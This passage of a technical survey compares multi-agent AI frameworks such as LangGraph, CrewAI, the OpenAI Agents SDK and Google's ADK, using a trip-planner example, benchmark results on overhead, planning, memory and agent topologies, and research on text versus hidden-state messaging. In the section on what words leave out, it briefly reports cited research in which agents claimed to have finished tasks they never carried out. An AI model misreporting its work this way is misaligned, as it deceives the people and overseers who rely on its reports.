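In LangGraph, agents can work together without addressing each other. For example, a flight agent can write a fare into shared state for a hotel agent to read. LangChain describes the state as a set of named values, usually with declared types. Each node in the graph reads the state, does its work and returns changes to some of the values. Many graphs also keep the conversation in the state as a list of messages.

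LangGraph runs in supersteps, as Microsoft Agent Framework does, and each value can have a reducer, a function that combines a node's update with the current value. Without a reducer, the update replaces the current value. A developer could give a value called `spent` a reducer that adds, so that a 320-dollar flight and a 240-dollar room from the same superstep come to 560 dollars. But the reducer can't prevent the overspending, because it adds up the prices after each agent has already made its choice. It would also add a second fare to the first if the flight agent searched again. Keeping the flight and hotel prices in separate values would avoid this double counting, and a function could compare their sum with the 500-dollar limit before the graph continues.

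Such a function belongs on a conditional edge, where it reads the state and returns the name of the next node. A node can also return a `Command`, which both changes the state and names the next node. If the node contains a model, the model can choose where the work goes, much like a handoff. LangChain warns against also giving that node a fixed edge, because both routes would then run. When the number of items isn't known in advance, `Send` starts one copy of a node for each item. If the planner lists five neighbourhoods, five hotel searches can run in parallel, each with its own input.

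With a checkpointer attached, LangGraph saves the state at the end of each superstep. A node can request approval by calling `interrupt()`, which pauses the run until a person answers. The node then starts again from its first line, so if it pays for the flight before calling `interrupt()`, it would pay twice. Developers can add nodes while a run is paused, but if they remove or rename the node that the run is about to enter, the run will fail when it resumes.

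By default, LangGraph stops a run after 10,007 supersteps. Two agents that kept asking each other for clarification, with one message per superstep, could therefore exchange about 10,000 messages before the run stopped. Most trip planners would need a far lower limit.

LangGraph reached version 1.0 in October 2025, and LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) dates its latest release to 20 November 2026.

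### CrewAI: roles and delegation

CrewAI models a group of agents on a team of employees. The developer gives each agent a role, a goal and a backstory in plain language, and writes tasks, each with a description and an expected output. In a sequential crew, the tasks run in order, and the developer can pass the output of one task to another as context. In a hierarchical crew, a manager agent assigns the work.

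Agents can also delegate while they work. According to CrewAI's *Collaboration*, setting `allow_delegation=True` gives an agent one tool for delegating a task to a coworker and another for asking a coworker a question. Both tools take the task or question, some context and the coworker's name as text. If the hotel agent needs the traveller's arrival time, its model can use the second tool to get it from the flight agent and then continue with the answer.

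The delegating model has to write the context, so it may leave out something the coworker needs. If agents ask each other too many questions, CrewAI recommends clearer roles and fuller task descriptions. If they delegate back and forth indefinitely, it recommends allowing the manager to delegate and switching delegation off for the specialists, which reliably stops them from passing work on. CrewAI suggests writing finer rules, such as which colleague to consult about design, into the agent's backstory, but a model may not follow them.

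Developers who want a fixed route can use Flows, which offer event-driven control. CrewAI's *Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework* contrasts them with crews, which give agents autonomy. Flows can also ask a person for feedback, and CrewAI fixed several bugs in that feature in version 1.12.1. By version 1.15.21, released on 9 September 2026, CrewAI could also save checkpoints, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

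### OpenAI Agents SDK: who answers the user?

OpenAI's design centres on the choice between handoffs and tool calls. In *Orchestration and handoffs*, OpenAI tells developers to decide first which agent should be responsible for the final answer. A handoff is appropriate if a billing specialist should take over a customer's conversation. If a main agent only needs a summary from a specialist, it should call the specialist as a tool and write the answer itself. By this test, the trip planner's flight and hotel agents should be tools, since the traveller wants one itinerary.

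A handoff is also presented to the model as a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that an agent allowed to hand off to a "Refund Agent" has a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls it, the refund agent takes over the conversation and by default receives its entire history.

In version 0.6.0, OpenAI packed the history into a single message by default, to give the next agent a short and predictable recap. In version 0.7.0, it turned this off unless the developer asks for it. Developers can also filter the history themselves. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls, which shortens the prompt but can also remove facts. If the fare appeared only in a search result, the hotel agent would no longer see it.

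A handoff can also carry typed data. For example, the developer might require the flight agent to supply the fare as a number. That number goes to a function the developer writes, which can store or log it, while the next agent continues from the conversation.

OpenAI advises starting with a single agent, because each additional one brings more prompts, more logs and more places where a person may have to approve something. OpenAI's SDK returns resumable state and identifies the agent that acted last, so the program can continue the conversation. Version 0.26.0, released on 24 November, supports more than 100 models besides OpenAI's own (OpenAI, 2026). The SDK is still below version 1.0, unlike LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's kit.

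### Google's Agent Development Kit: limits on each sub-agent

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is also open source and works with other companies' models. Google's *Build collaborative agent teams* gives the example of a travel planner in which a coordinator has a weather agent and a flight agent below it. ADK automatically gives the coordinator a tool for delegating to each agent.

The distinctive feature is a mode that sets how independently each sub-agent may act. In chat mode, the default, a sub-agent talks freely with the user and stays in control until it transfers control. In task mode, it may ask the user for clarification and returns to the coordinator when it finishes. In single-turn mode, it can't contact the user, and several such agents can run in parallel.

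Agents in task and single-turn mode work from their own isolated part of the session. If the flight and hotel agents search in parallel, neither sees the other's price. The coordinator receives both results and has to add the two prices itself to find the total of 560 dollars. Google's example does declare types for the flight agent's input and output, so the coordinator can receive the fare in a fixed field.

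Version 1 of ADK was looser. Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* describes a tree of agents, each with at most one parent, in which a model passed control to another agent by calling `transfer_to_agent` with that agent's name. Agents also shared session state, so one could save a result under a key for another to read. Google advised parallel agents to write under different keys so that they would not overwrite each other's results.

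Google released version 2.0 of its Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python in May 2026. It added workflow graphs and dynamic workflows, in which ordinary code determines the route. Google's tutorial *ADK 2 Orchestration* recommends a graph when the developer can draw the flow before the input arrives, and a coordinator when the team of agents is known but each request needs only some of them. Dynamic workflows are for work whose structure depends on the input.

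Task mode did not work inside graphs in the first 2.0 release for Python, but by version 2.15.1, released on 25 November 2026, Google (2026) listed task agents as workflow nodes. The same release can require a person to confirm a tool call before it runs. The documentation index, Google's *Agent Development Kit (ADK)*, also has pages on resuming agents and rewinding sessions.

### Comparison of the frameworks

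These frameworks have become harder to classify by who controls the next step. Orogat and colleagues classify LangGraph as developer-controlled and CrewAI as agent-controlled, but a model inside a LangGraph node can choose where to go next, and CrewAI's Flows let the developer set the route. The frameworks still differ more in what the next agent reads and in how much work it takes to save and resume a run.

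| Framework | Control of the next step | Form of messages | Shared state | Saving and resuming | Human approval | Adding an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | The active agent, an orchestrator or the developer's steps | Typed events between steps; mostly text between agents | A store with a lock and optional types | The developer saves snapshots, or a plugin logs each step | An event requests input and the run waits | Add it to the workflow and to other agents' handoff lists, or wrap it as a tool |
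| LangGraph | Fixed or conditional edges, or a node's own choice | Changes to shared values, often including a message list | Central to the design; reducers combine updates | Automatic after each superstep, with a checkpointer | `interrupt()` pauses a node | Add a node and its edges, then recompile the graph |
| CrewAI | Task order, a manager or a delegating agent; the developer in Flows | Text | Earlier outputs passed as context; optional memory | Checkpoints | Feedback requests in Flows | Write its role, goal and backstory, then add it to the crew |
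| OpenAI Agents SDK | The active agent or a manager agent | Conversation history; optional typed data at a handoff | Conversation history, plus a context object for the developer's code | Resumable run state | Approval points during a run | Add it to another agent's handoffs or tools |
| Google ADK | A coordinator, a graph or the developer's code | Text, or data with a declared schema | Session state, stored under keys | Resumable agents; sessions can be rewound | Confirmation before a tool runs | Add it to a coordinator's sub-agents, or to a graph |
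| Microsoft Agent Framework | Graph edges, or a model in group chat, handoff and Magentic patterns | Typed messages, which may contain plain text | Available to all steps of a workflow | Checkpoints after each superstep | The workflow sends a request and pauses | Add an executor and its edges, or add it to a ready-made pattern |

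## How much does the choice of framework change the result?

With the same model and task, the choice of framework can multiply a job's token use by almost 20 and its running time by about 60. It can also change accuracy, by up to 32 percentage points in one experiment. But these extremes come from particular features, such as a simulated storyteller or a required format for plans, which developers can sometimes switch off without changing frameworks.

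Most of the measurements come from MAFBench, a benchmark that Orogat and colleagues built to compare frameworks. In each experiment they varied one design choice and kept the task and model fixed, though they repeated the planning experiment on ten models. They tested nine systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Agno, OpenAgents, Concordia, the coding assistant OpenHands and a minimal framework of their own. They did not test LlamaIndex or Microsoft Agent Framework, and their version of AutoGen was 0.7.5, released after Microsoft rewrote it.

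Only the latency test covers all nine frameworks. The memory test compares four, the planning test uses CrewAI alone, and the test of large groups runs on code the researchers wrote themselves. To save money, they ran most configurations only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Many of those runs used small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so even large differences may not hold for current models.

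### The trip planner in three designs

Orogat and colleagues built the Boston-to-New York planner three ways, each with GPT-4o-mini, to compare the overhead when the developer, the agents or an environment decides the next step. The third version uses their own minimal framework, in which agents interact only through a shared environment.

| Version | Who controls the next step | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
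|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The developer | 4 | 138 | 45 |
| CrewAI | The agents | 7 | 2,677 | 463 |
| Minimal framework | The environment | 4 | 296 | 204 |

In the LangGraph version, each of the four agents called the model once. The program ran the search and the calculator as separate nodes at fixed points, so the prompts didn't have to describe tools and the model didn't have to decide whether to use them. CrewAI attaches tools to agents, so the flight, hotel and budget agents each needed a second call to read a tool's result, for a total of seven calls. CrewAI also doesn't expose all the prompts it writes for delegation, so the researchers could count its tokens but couldn't read everything it sent.

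At the Claude Fable 5.1 prices given earlier, the same token counts would cost about 0.4 cents per trip with LangGraph and 5 cents with CrewAI, or about $4,000 and $50,000 for a million trips. But the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the itineraries, and 45 output tokens across four replies is only about 11 per agent, which is very little for a travel plan.

Part of the gap also comes from where the developer put the tools. A developer can attach a tool to an agent in LangGraph too, and when Orogat and colleagues did this, the result depended on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions described the tool as optional, GPT-4o-mini never called it and produced no valid plan. When they described it as the way to get prices, the model called it and finished the job. Claude Opus 5 called the tool under both wordings. Putting the tool in a fixed node guarantees the call with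 any model.

### Delay on a trivial question

To measure the delay a framework adds, the researchers asked each system "What is 2+2?" 50 times, again with GPT-4o-mini. They separated the time spent waiting for the model from the time spent in the framework's own code.

| System | Median time (ms) | Time outside the model call (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model call | 495 | – |
| Minimal framework | 522 | 13.7 |
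| OpenAgents | 527 | 0.06 |
| LangGraph | 548 | 1.7 |
| OpenHands | 657 | 12.1 |
| CrewAI | 741 | 16.5 |
| Agno | 902 | 365 |
| AutoGen | 964 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1,275 | 20.8 |
| Concordia | 30,564 | 28,643 |

AutoGen took almost twice as long as a direct call, but its own code accounts for only about 6 milliseconds of the difference. The rest was time spent waiting for the model's reply, so the ranking of the faster systems is a poor guide to which library is efficient. All the frameworks except Agno and Concordia add about 20 milliseconds or less. Three extra model calls, at roughly half a second each, would slow the trip planner far more.

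Concordia took 30.6 seconds and wrote about 100,000 characters, while the other systems wrote about 15. Concordia is a simulation library, so it treats even an arithmetic question as a scene in a story. A "game master" describes the situation, the agent declares an action, and the game master narrates what happens next.

A framework in which an environment controls the agents doesn't have to be slow. Orogat and colleagues tested this with their minimal framework, which keeps the environment between the agents but replaces the game master with ordinary code that checks and applies each action. Its median time was 522 milliseconds. An environment can do this work in a few milliseconds, so Concordia's delay comes from its implementation. Prompt length doesn't explain the delay, because OpenHands sent prompts of nearly the same length and spent only 12 milliseconds outside the model call.

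The minimal version also leaves out the storytelling, the reason people use Concordia. A researcher who wants a narrated simulation would have to add some of it back, and the experiment doesn't show how fast a well-written version could run. Concordia made only about three model calls per question, and more than 90% of the time passed outside them, so the game master's use of a model isn't the main reason Concordia is slow.

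### Plans in a required format

CrewAI can ask the model for a plan before an agent starts work. The plan must follow a set structure, or schema, and CrewAI adds the plan to the task description. Orogat and colleagues compared this option with no plan and with a free-form plan that the same model wrote in prose. They used questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and a 100-problem sample of MATH, the competition problems on which Wu and colleagues had tested AutoGen.

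The table gives a selection of the results. The last column compares the running time under CrewAI's plan with the time under no plan.

| Model and test | Correct with no plan | Correct with CrewAI's plan | Correct with a free-form plan | Format failures with CrewAI's plan | Running time with CrewAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 13.0% | 3.4% | 28.7% | 84.7% | 2.2× |
| Qwen-7B, CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 41.0% | 18.2× |
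| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 4.8% | 31.3× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 80.0% | 48.0% | 76.0% | 49.0% | 11.4× |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 86.5% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 1.5× |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 86.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 1.2× |

A format failure means the model's plan didn't fit the schema, so CrewAI couldn't read it, even if the plan was sensible. Qwen-7B, a small open model, failed this way on more than four in five GSM8K questions. When the same model could plan in prose, it had no format failures and answered more than twice as many questions correctly as it did with no plan.

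The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to formatting rather than to bad reasoning. That explanation fits the small models but not GPT-4.1, which produced no format failures and still fell from 86% to 60% on MATH. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 94.2% without a plan to 80.7% with CrewAI's plan and 78.2% with a free-form one. Perhaps a capable model that already works through a problem gains nothing from a separate plan and sometimes follows a bad one.

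Planning takes extra time even when the model always follows the format. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini had no format failures on any of the three tests, but they still took 1.2 to 4.8 times as long with CrewAI's planning switched on, because CrewAI has to request the plan and check it before the task starts. With such a model, planning is useful only if it improves the answers enough to justify the wait. This experiment is better supported than most of the others because the researchers repeated it five times on four of the models.

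### Job titles and instructions

Orogat and colleagues tested whether giving an agent a role such as "data scientist" improves its work. They had GPT-4o-mini write programs that predict a value from a table of data, then scored the predictions. They did this on five datasets, using four different job titles and also no title.

The titles made almost no difference. On a dataset about WiFi, all five versions scored 37.3 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Asking the model to plan first didn't help either. Telling it how a data scientist would proceed raised the WiFi score to between 64 and 67, and the score on Yelp reviews from about 42 to between 96 and 100. A perfect score at predicting star ratings suggests that some column gave the answer away, so the Yelp gain may be misleadingly large. The instructions added only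 a few points on a fourth classification dataset and changed nothing on the one task that involved predicting a number.

For the trip planner, this suggests that the instruction "Check the total price, including baggage fees, before choosing a fare" would help more than "You are an expert travel agent." Both can be used in any of the frameworks.

### Memory, and facts that change

An agent that works for weeks can't fit its whole history into each prompt, so a framework has to select what the model reads. CrewAI stores past text and searches it for relevant passages. Agno and the OpenAI Agents SDK put recent history back into the prompt. LangGraph can do both, and the researchers tested it with and without recent history. All the main runs used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

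No method was best at everything. For finding particular facts, LangGraph's combination of search and a little recent history scored 44.9 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for search alone and 19.1 for Agno. For questions about a long text as a whole, LangGraph did best with search alone, at 30.4. Orogat and colleagues think recent history interferes with the retrieved passages on these broader questions.

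Learning from examples during a session did require recent history. The OpenAI SDK's score on that test rose from 1.2 to 20.7 as the researchers raised its history-retention setting from 50 to 8,192. LangGraph's combination reached 28.9 with a setting of only 1,024, so searching for the relevant examples helped more than keeping more of them. Scores were low throughout, and even the best configuration averaged only 23.8 across all the tests.

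All the frameworks did badly when a fact changed. Suppose the traveller gives a budget of 500 dollars and later raises it to 600. A memory that only adds text will then contain both figures, and a search may return the old one. LangGraph with search alone scored 20.2 on questions directly about a changed fact. Every design scored below 5 on questions that needed the changed fact as one step in a longer chain, such as whether the traveller can now afford a particular hotel.

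None of the frameworks tested has a built-in, controlled way to revise or remove a stored fact. Developers can avoid the problem for facts they know in advance will change, for example by keeping the budget as a number in LangGraph's shared state. That doesn't help with a preference the traveller mentions in passing, which ends up in the text memory because nobody made a field for it.

### Groups of 4 to 100 agents

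The trip planner has four agents, few enough for each to read everything. In a larger group, an agent may be able to message only some of the others, and the pattern of these links is the group's topology. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, adapted five classic problems from distributed computing to test whether agents can coordinate under such limits:

- In colouring, each agent joins one of a fixed number of teams, and no two neighbours may join the same one. A group could use this to keep linked agents from doing the same job.
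- In matching, agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours are left.
- In vertex cover, the group picks coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end, with no coordinator to spare.
- In leader election, exactly one agent must end up as the leader.
- In consensus, all agents must choose the same value, 0 or 1.

Each agent knows its neighbours' names and the size of the group. In every round, all agents write to their neighbours at the same time and read the replies in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives its final answer without seeing the others' answers.

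Agents get 2*D* + 1 rounds for leader election and consensus, where *D* is the diameter of the network, the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. If every agent can message every other, *D* is 1 and the agents get 3 rounds. In a line of 16 agents, *D* is 15 and they get 31 rounds.

Orogat and colleagues ran these tasks with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents. They found that the frameworks had no built-in way for agents to exchange messages over many rounds along arbitrary links, so the researchers wrote the messaging code themselves. They used a line and a hierarchy to represent role-based frameworks such as CrewAI, and a fully connected network to represent Concordia's shared environment. The results therefore compare topologies and can't show whether LangGraph or CrewAI coordinates better.

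The table covers three of the topologies with 100 agents. A small-world network has mostly local links and a few shortcuts. A Delaunay network links agents that are close together on a map, so messages take longer to cross it.

| Task, with 100 agents | Small-world | Delaunay | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 0.98 | 0.81 | Not reported |
| Matching | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Vertex cover | 0.81 | 0.80 | Not reported |
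| Leader election | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |
| Consensus | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

No topology is best for every task. The paper's abstract reports a fall from above 90% to below 30% when the structure doesn't suit the task, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In colouring, all the scores reported for 100 agents lie between 0.81 and 0.98. In vertex cover, the small-world and Delaunay networks score almost the same. The zero for matching may be a mistake, because the table lists the same token count and running time for that run as for consensus on the same kind of network.

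Adding agents also affected the tasks differently. On small-world networks, the score for colouring stayed above 0.9 from 8 agents to 100. Between 16 and 100 agents, the score for matching fell from 0.88 to 0.68 and for vertex cover from 0.99 to 0.81. Token use grew faster than the number of agents. Colouring took about 125,000 tokens with 4 agents and 10.4 million with 100, or 83 times as many tokens for 25 times as many agents. A scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links, scored about as well with 5.7 million tokens.

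Dense links helped most clearly on the consensus task. The fully connected network succeeded at every size in 3 rounds. With 100 agents, it used 2.6 million tokens, while the small-world network used 10.7 million over 15 rounds and failed. Lines of agents quickly became impractical, since 50 agents in a line would need 99 rounds and the researchers excluded runs of more than 40 rounds.

The model matters too, probably more than these results suggest, and a topology that fails with one model may work with another. Grötschla and colleagues tested ten models on sparse networks of 4 to 16 agents, with the same number of rounds for consensus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached consensus every time, although sparse networks failed at this task in MAFBench. In leader election, success ranged from 19% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same set of networks.

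Scores from the two studies are otherwise hard to compare. In *AgentsNet* a group passes only if its whole answer is correct, while MAFBench gives partial credit for colouring, matching and vertex cover. Under the stricter rule, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell to almost zero on every task with 100 agents, though most of the agents may still have made acceptable choices. In transcripts from the smaller groups, some failures came from agents agreeing on a strategy too late to carry it out, or following one without telling their neighbours.

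*MultiAgentBench*, which tests collaboration and competition on more realistic tasks, found that a graph structure worked best in its research scenario. This may not extend to a trip planner, whose agents mostly need to pass on a few prices rather than do research together.

### What developers report

Benchmarks don't measure how long it takes to learn a framework or to repair a program after an upgrade. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* covers both, and it includes LlamaIndex. The researchers collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub, along with 8,710 discussions about them, and then gathered 11,910 discussions about ten frameworks. GPT-4 models summarised and sorted the discussions, and people checked part of the output.

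More than 80% of developers reported difficulty finding the framework that best suited their needs. A framework's popularity on GitHub was a poor guide to how often the projects used it. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, had 59,200 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") but appeared in only two of the projects. LangGraph had about a third as many stars and appeared in 26.

The study also reports that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combined two or more frameworks, for example LangChain to run the steps and LlamaIndex to search documents. That figure is hard to reconcile with the study's own counts. A quarter of 1,575 projects is about 394, and if 96% of those used at least two frameworks each, there would be more than 750 uses. The ten frameworks together appear only 199 times in the whole sample. The 96% may refer to a smaller set of projects or to a wider range of libraries.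 Projects can clearly combine frameworks, but the study doesn't establish that nearly all of them do.

The researchers found AutoGen easy to learn at first, thanks to more than 200 worked examples, but harder once developers needed fine control over the conversation. LangChain was quick for prototypes, but about 42% of developers said its layers of abstraction slowed them down on complex or unusual work. One described going through seven layers of code to make a single change. LlamaIndex was intuitive but had scattered documentation and took a lot of time to debug. The study praises CrewAI's documentation in a summary but calls it insufficient in the detailed results.

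The most common logic error in the study was a task that didn't stop properly, which accounted for about 22% of all failures. Turn limits like those described earlier prevent endless loops, but they don't detect when the task is done. About 24% of the technical obstacles came from version conflicts between a framework and the software it depends on.

These percentages show what people complained about, not how often things went wrong. LangChain accounts for half of the 11,910 discussions and CrewAI for only 224, so the findings about CrewAI are based on much less evidence. The sample also leaves out private company code.

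The researchers judged AutoGen and LangChain the hardest to maintain, despite their large communities. AutoGen's move from version 0.2 to 0.4 changed how developers define tools, and the split in the project left them with several similarly named packages to choose from. Upgrading LlamaIndex was less risky, although developers lacked guides for moving between versions. The data end in July 2025, three months before Microsoft announced Agent Framework, which meant another migration for AutoGen's users to plan.

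## What is gained and lost when agents communicate in text?

Text lets agents that run on different companies' models work together, and people can read what the agents tell each other. But a message takes time to write, uses tokens again whenever another agent reads it, and leaves out most of what the sender's model computed. Messages with defined data types prevent some of the resulting misunderstandings. Researchers have built systems in which models pass on their internal states instead of words. These can be several times faster, but they require access to the models' internals, and people can't read the messages.

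### How a message becomes part of a prompt

In simplified form, the flight agent's message to the hotel agent might look like this:

```
{
  "from": "flight_agent",
  "role": "assistant",
  "text": "Found an evening return for around 320, bags extra.",
  "tool_result": {"fare": 318.40, "bag_fee": 35.00, "currency": "USD"},
  "data": {"flight_price": 320}
}
```

The role shows whether the content came from a user, a model or a tool. The flight agent's model wrote the text, and the flight search returned the tool result. The last field is a typed object, which exists only if the developer asked for one.

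A language model can't receive an object like this directly, so the framework converts the parts it shares into text and adds them to the hotel agent's prompt, along with that agent's instructions and the traveller's request. Leaving out some parts can mislead the hotel agent. If it gets only the sentence, it may calculate that $180 of the $500 remains, but the tool result lists the flight at $353.40 with one bag, which leaves $146.60.

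*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) timed a text exchange between two small Qwen models. The first model wrote an 80-token analysis of a test question, and the second read it together with the question. The second model's prompt grew from 170 tokens to 332, and the exchange took 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds when the second model answered alone. Writing the analysis took 1.3 of the 1.6 seconds, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a whole prompt in parallel.

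### The token cost of a discussion

Most messages in the trip planner go in one direction. Agents that debate a question in rounds use far more tokens, because each agent has to read what all the others wrote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how many tokens this takes.

Suppose *K* agents talk for *T* rounds. Each agent has a prompt of *c* tokens and writes a message of *m* tokens in every round. Reading the prompts and writing the messages takes *KT*(*c* + *m*) tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads the previous round's messages from its *K* − 1 peers, which adds (*K* − 1)*m* tokens per agent per round. The total is

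*KT*(*c* + *m*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*m*.

With four agents, three rounds, 500-token prompts and 300-token messages, the first term is 12 × 800 = 9,600 and the second is 2 × 4 × 3 × 300 = 7,200, so the discussion uses 16,800 tokens. One model answering once uses 800 tokens, so 21 independent answers would use as many tokens as the discussion.

The cost rises if every agent reads the full history, including its own earlier messages. Each agent then reads four messages in the second round and eight in the third. Across the four agents that comes to 14,400 tokens of reading instead of 7,200, and the total is 24,000 tokens, or 30 independent answers. The gap widens quickly as the discussion goes on:

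| Agents | Rounds | Independent answers for the same tokens, reading only peers' last messages | Independent answers for the same tokens, reading the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 46.5 | 114 |
| 8 | 3 | 66 | 96 |

The first discussion uses about 21 times as many tokens as an independent answer but costs about 16 times as much, because most of the extra tokens are input, which is cheaper than output. At the Claude Fable 5.1 prices given earlier, the discussion costs 31 cents and an independent answer costs 2 cents.

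The formula also assumes that all messages are equally long, but real messages vary in length. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated exam questions for three rounds and used an average of 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent answers would use. This comparison doesn't show whether a debate gives better answers than a vote among that many samples.

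### What the words leave out

A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 130,000, so a token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, compares this with the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model makes that choice. A hidden state typically has at least 4,096 numbers, and Liu puts its raw capacity at more than 40,000 bits. It reflects the model's possible choices and how likely each one was. If the flight agent's model rated a cheap flight with a long stop and a direct flight almost equally, its message may mention only the one it chose.

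The comparison makes text look worse than it is, because capacity is only an upper limit on useful information and a message usually contains many tokens. A developer who wants the hotel agent to receive the runner-up too can prompt the flight agent to list its three best fares.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a broader case against text in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* Many different internal states can lead a model to write the same sentence, so the reader can't recover the sender's state from it. Each exchange therefore introduces an error, and over many rounds the errors add up until the agents no longer agree on what they are doing. They conclude that natural language is the wrong medium for agents and suggest training models from the start for structured communication.

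The first step of this argument is sound, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. The hotel agent needs a price and some dates, which text can convey exactly, and has no use for most of the flight agent's internal state. Errors don't have to accumulate either, because an agent can reread the original request or check a tool result. Zhou and colleagues offer no experiment of their own on this point. They cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks they had never carried out. A booking reference from the airline would prevent that, but it isn't clear that a richer channel would.

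A more practical problem is that summaries lose information. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by having one model summarise a document and a second model answer a question from the summary alone. With Qwen3-4B writing for Llama 3 8B, summaries averaging 117 tokens led to a score of 34.2 out of 100 across seven datasets, and summaries of 656 tokens raised it to 51.1. But when Gemma 3 12B wrote for Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 48.0 to 43.3 as the summaries grew from 676 tokens to 779.

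The summarising model wasn't given the question, so it had to guess which details would matter. Agents often have the same problem. A flight agent that isn't told about the hotel search may leave out the arrival time, and then the hotel agent can't determine whether the traveller will arrive after the front desk closes. Telling the sender what the receiver needs should help, as should passing on the original document if it fits in the prompt.

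Agents can also misinterpret a message that arrives intact. Fu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that tells a writing agent where to insert content in a web page. The coding agent treats a certain symbol as a paragraph break but doesn't make this clear in its instruction, so the writing agent puts the content in the wrong place.

### What protocols and typed messages fix

"Book a flight to Springfield" is a clear enough sentence, but there is a Springfield in Illinois and another in Massachusetts. A human travel agent would ask which one. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, use this example to explain what most agent protocols lack. They examined 18 protocols and divided the work of communicating into three layers:

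- The communication layer gets the message from one agent to another.
- The syntactic layer gives the message a format that both sides can parse.
- The semantic layer helps the agents agree on what the message means, for instance by asking for clarification, keeping track of shared context and checking results.

The first two layers are in good shape. Thirteen of the 18 protocols have explicit support for transport, and most also define message formats. Support for the semantic layer is much patchier, as this selection shows:

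| Protocol | Transport | Message format | Clarification | Shared context | Checking of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), for reaching tools and data | Explicit | Explicit | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | Explicit | Explicit | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| Agent2Agent (A2A), for calls between agents from different developers | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
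| ANP, for decentralised networks of agents | Explicit | Explicit | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |
| Agora, in which agents can renegotiate a format that fails | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

Yuan and colleagues based these ratings on specifications and stated goals, without running the protocols. One of the 18, CrowdES, has little or no support for anything on the list, including transport, so it may not belong in the comparison. The rating for A2A may seem inconsistent, because elsewhere they list A2A among the protocols that can't check whether two agents understand a request in the same way. The rating and that statement can both be true, because a protocol can give agents a way to ask "Which Springfield?" but still depend on the receiving agent's model to detect the ambiguity.

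If the protocol doesn't support clarification, developers have to add it through prompts or custom code. An instruction such as "ask if a city name is ambiguous" may work in one system, but an agent built by another company won't have it. Yuan and colleagues regard this as hidden technical debt, because each pair of systems ends up with its own workarounds.

A message with typed fields can remove some of the ambiguity. If the destination field accepts only airport codes, the sender has to choose a specific airport. The program can also reject a message with no date. These checks take little compute and catch errors before another model builds on them.

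But as with LlamaIndex's typed events, a value can have the right type and still be wrong or incomplete. The sender could fill in a valid code for the wrong Springfield, and the `flight_price` of 320 in the message at the start of this section leaves out the bag fee. Types also don't ensure that agents agree on what an action does. Yuan and colleagues use the example of a tool called `book_flight`. MCP lets the tool's provider describe its inputs and outputs precisely, but the calling agent may still expect the tool to hold a seat when it charges the traveller's card.

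Typed messages help most when ordinary code receives them. A model reads a typed message as text and can still misread it, though the labels and exact figures make it easier to interpret than a loose sentence.

### Why agents still use text

Almost every model can read and write text, including models that a developer can reach only through a provider's API. A flight-booking agent running on Claude can therefore work with a hotel-booking agent running on GPT, and the developer can replace either model without retraining the other. Text is even more useful when two companies connect their agents, because neither has to give the other access to its models.

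People can read text too. If the trip goes over budget, the developer can open the log, find "around 320, bags extra" and see where the money went. Liu considers this readability the decisive advantage of text, because debugging, safety reviews and human oversight all depend on it.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues report that agents in nearly all multi-agent systems still communicate in natural language. Liu says the field has already settled on a mixture, with text for anything people need to check and internal states for messages between agents, but that may be true only of research prototypes. Liu recommends passing internal states only when the agents work closely together, the user doesn't need to see their messages, the models have compatible internals and speed is critical.

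### Passing on a model's internal state

A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token. The attention mechanism compares each later token with the earlier keys to find which ones are relevant, then mixes in the corresponding values. The model saves the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache is the model's only record of the prompt while it writes a reply.

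When two agents communicate in text, the first builds a cache and uses it to write a message, then the second builds its own cache from that message. Sending the first agent's cache directly would avoid writing and rereading the message.

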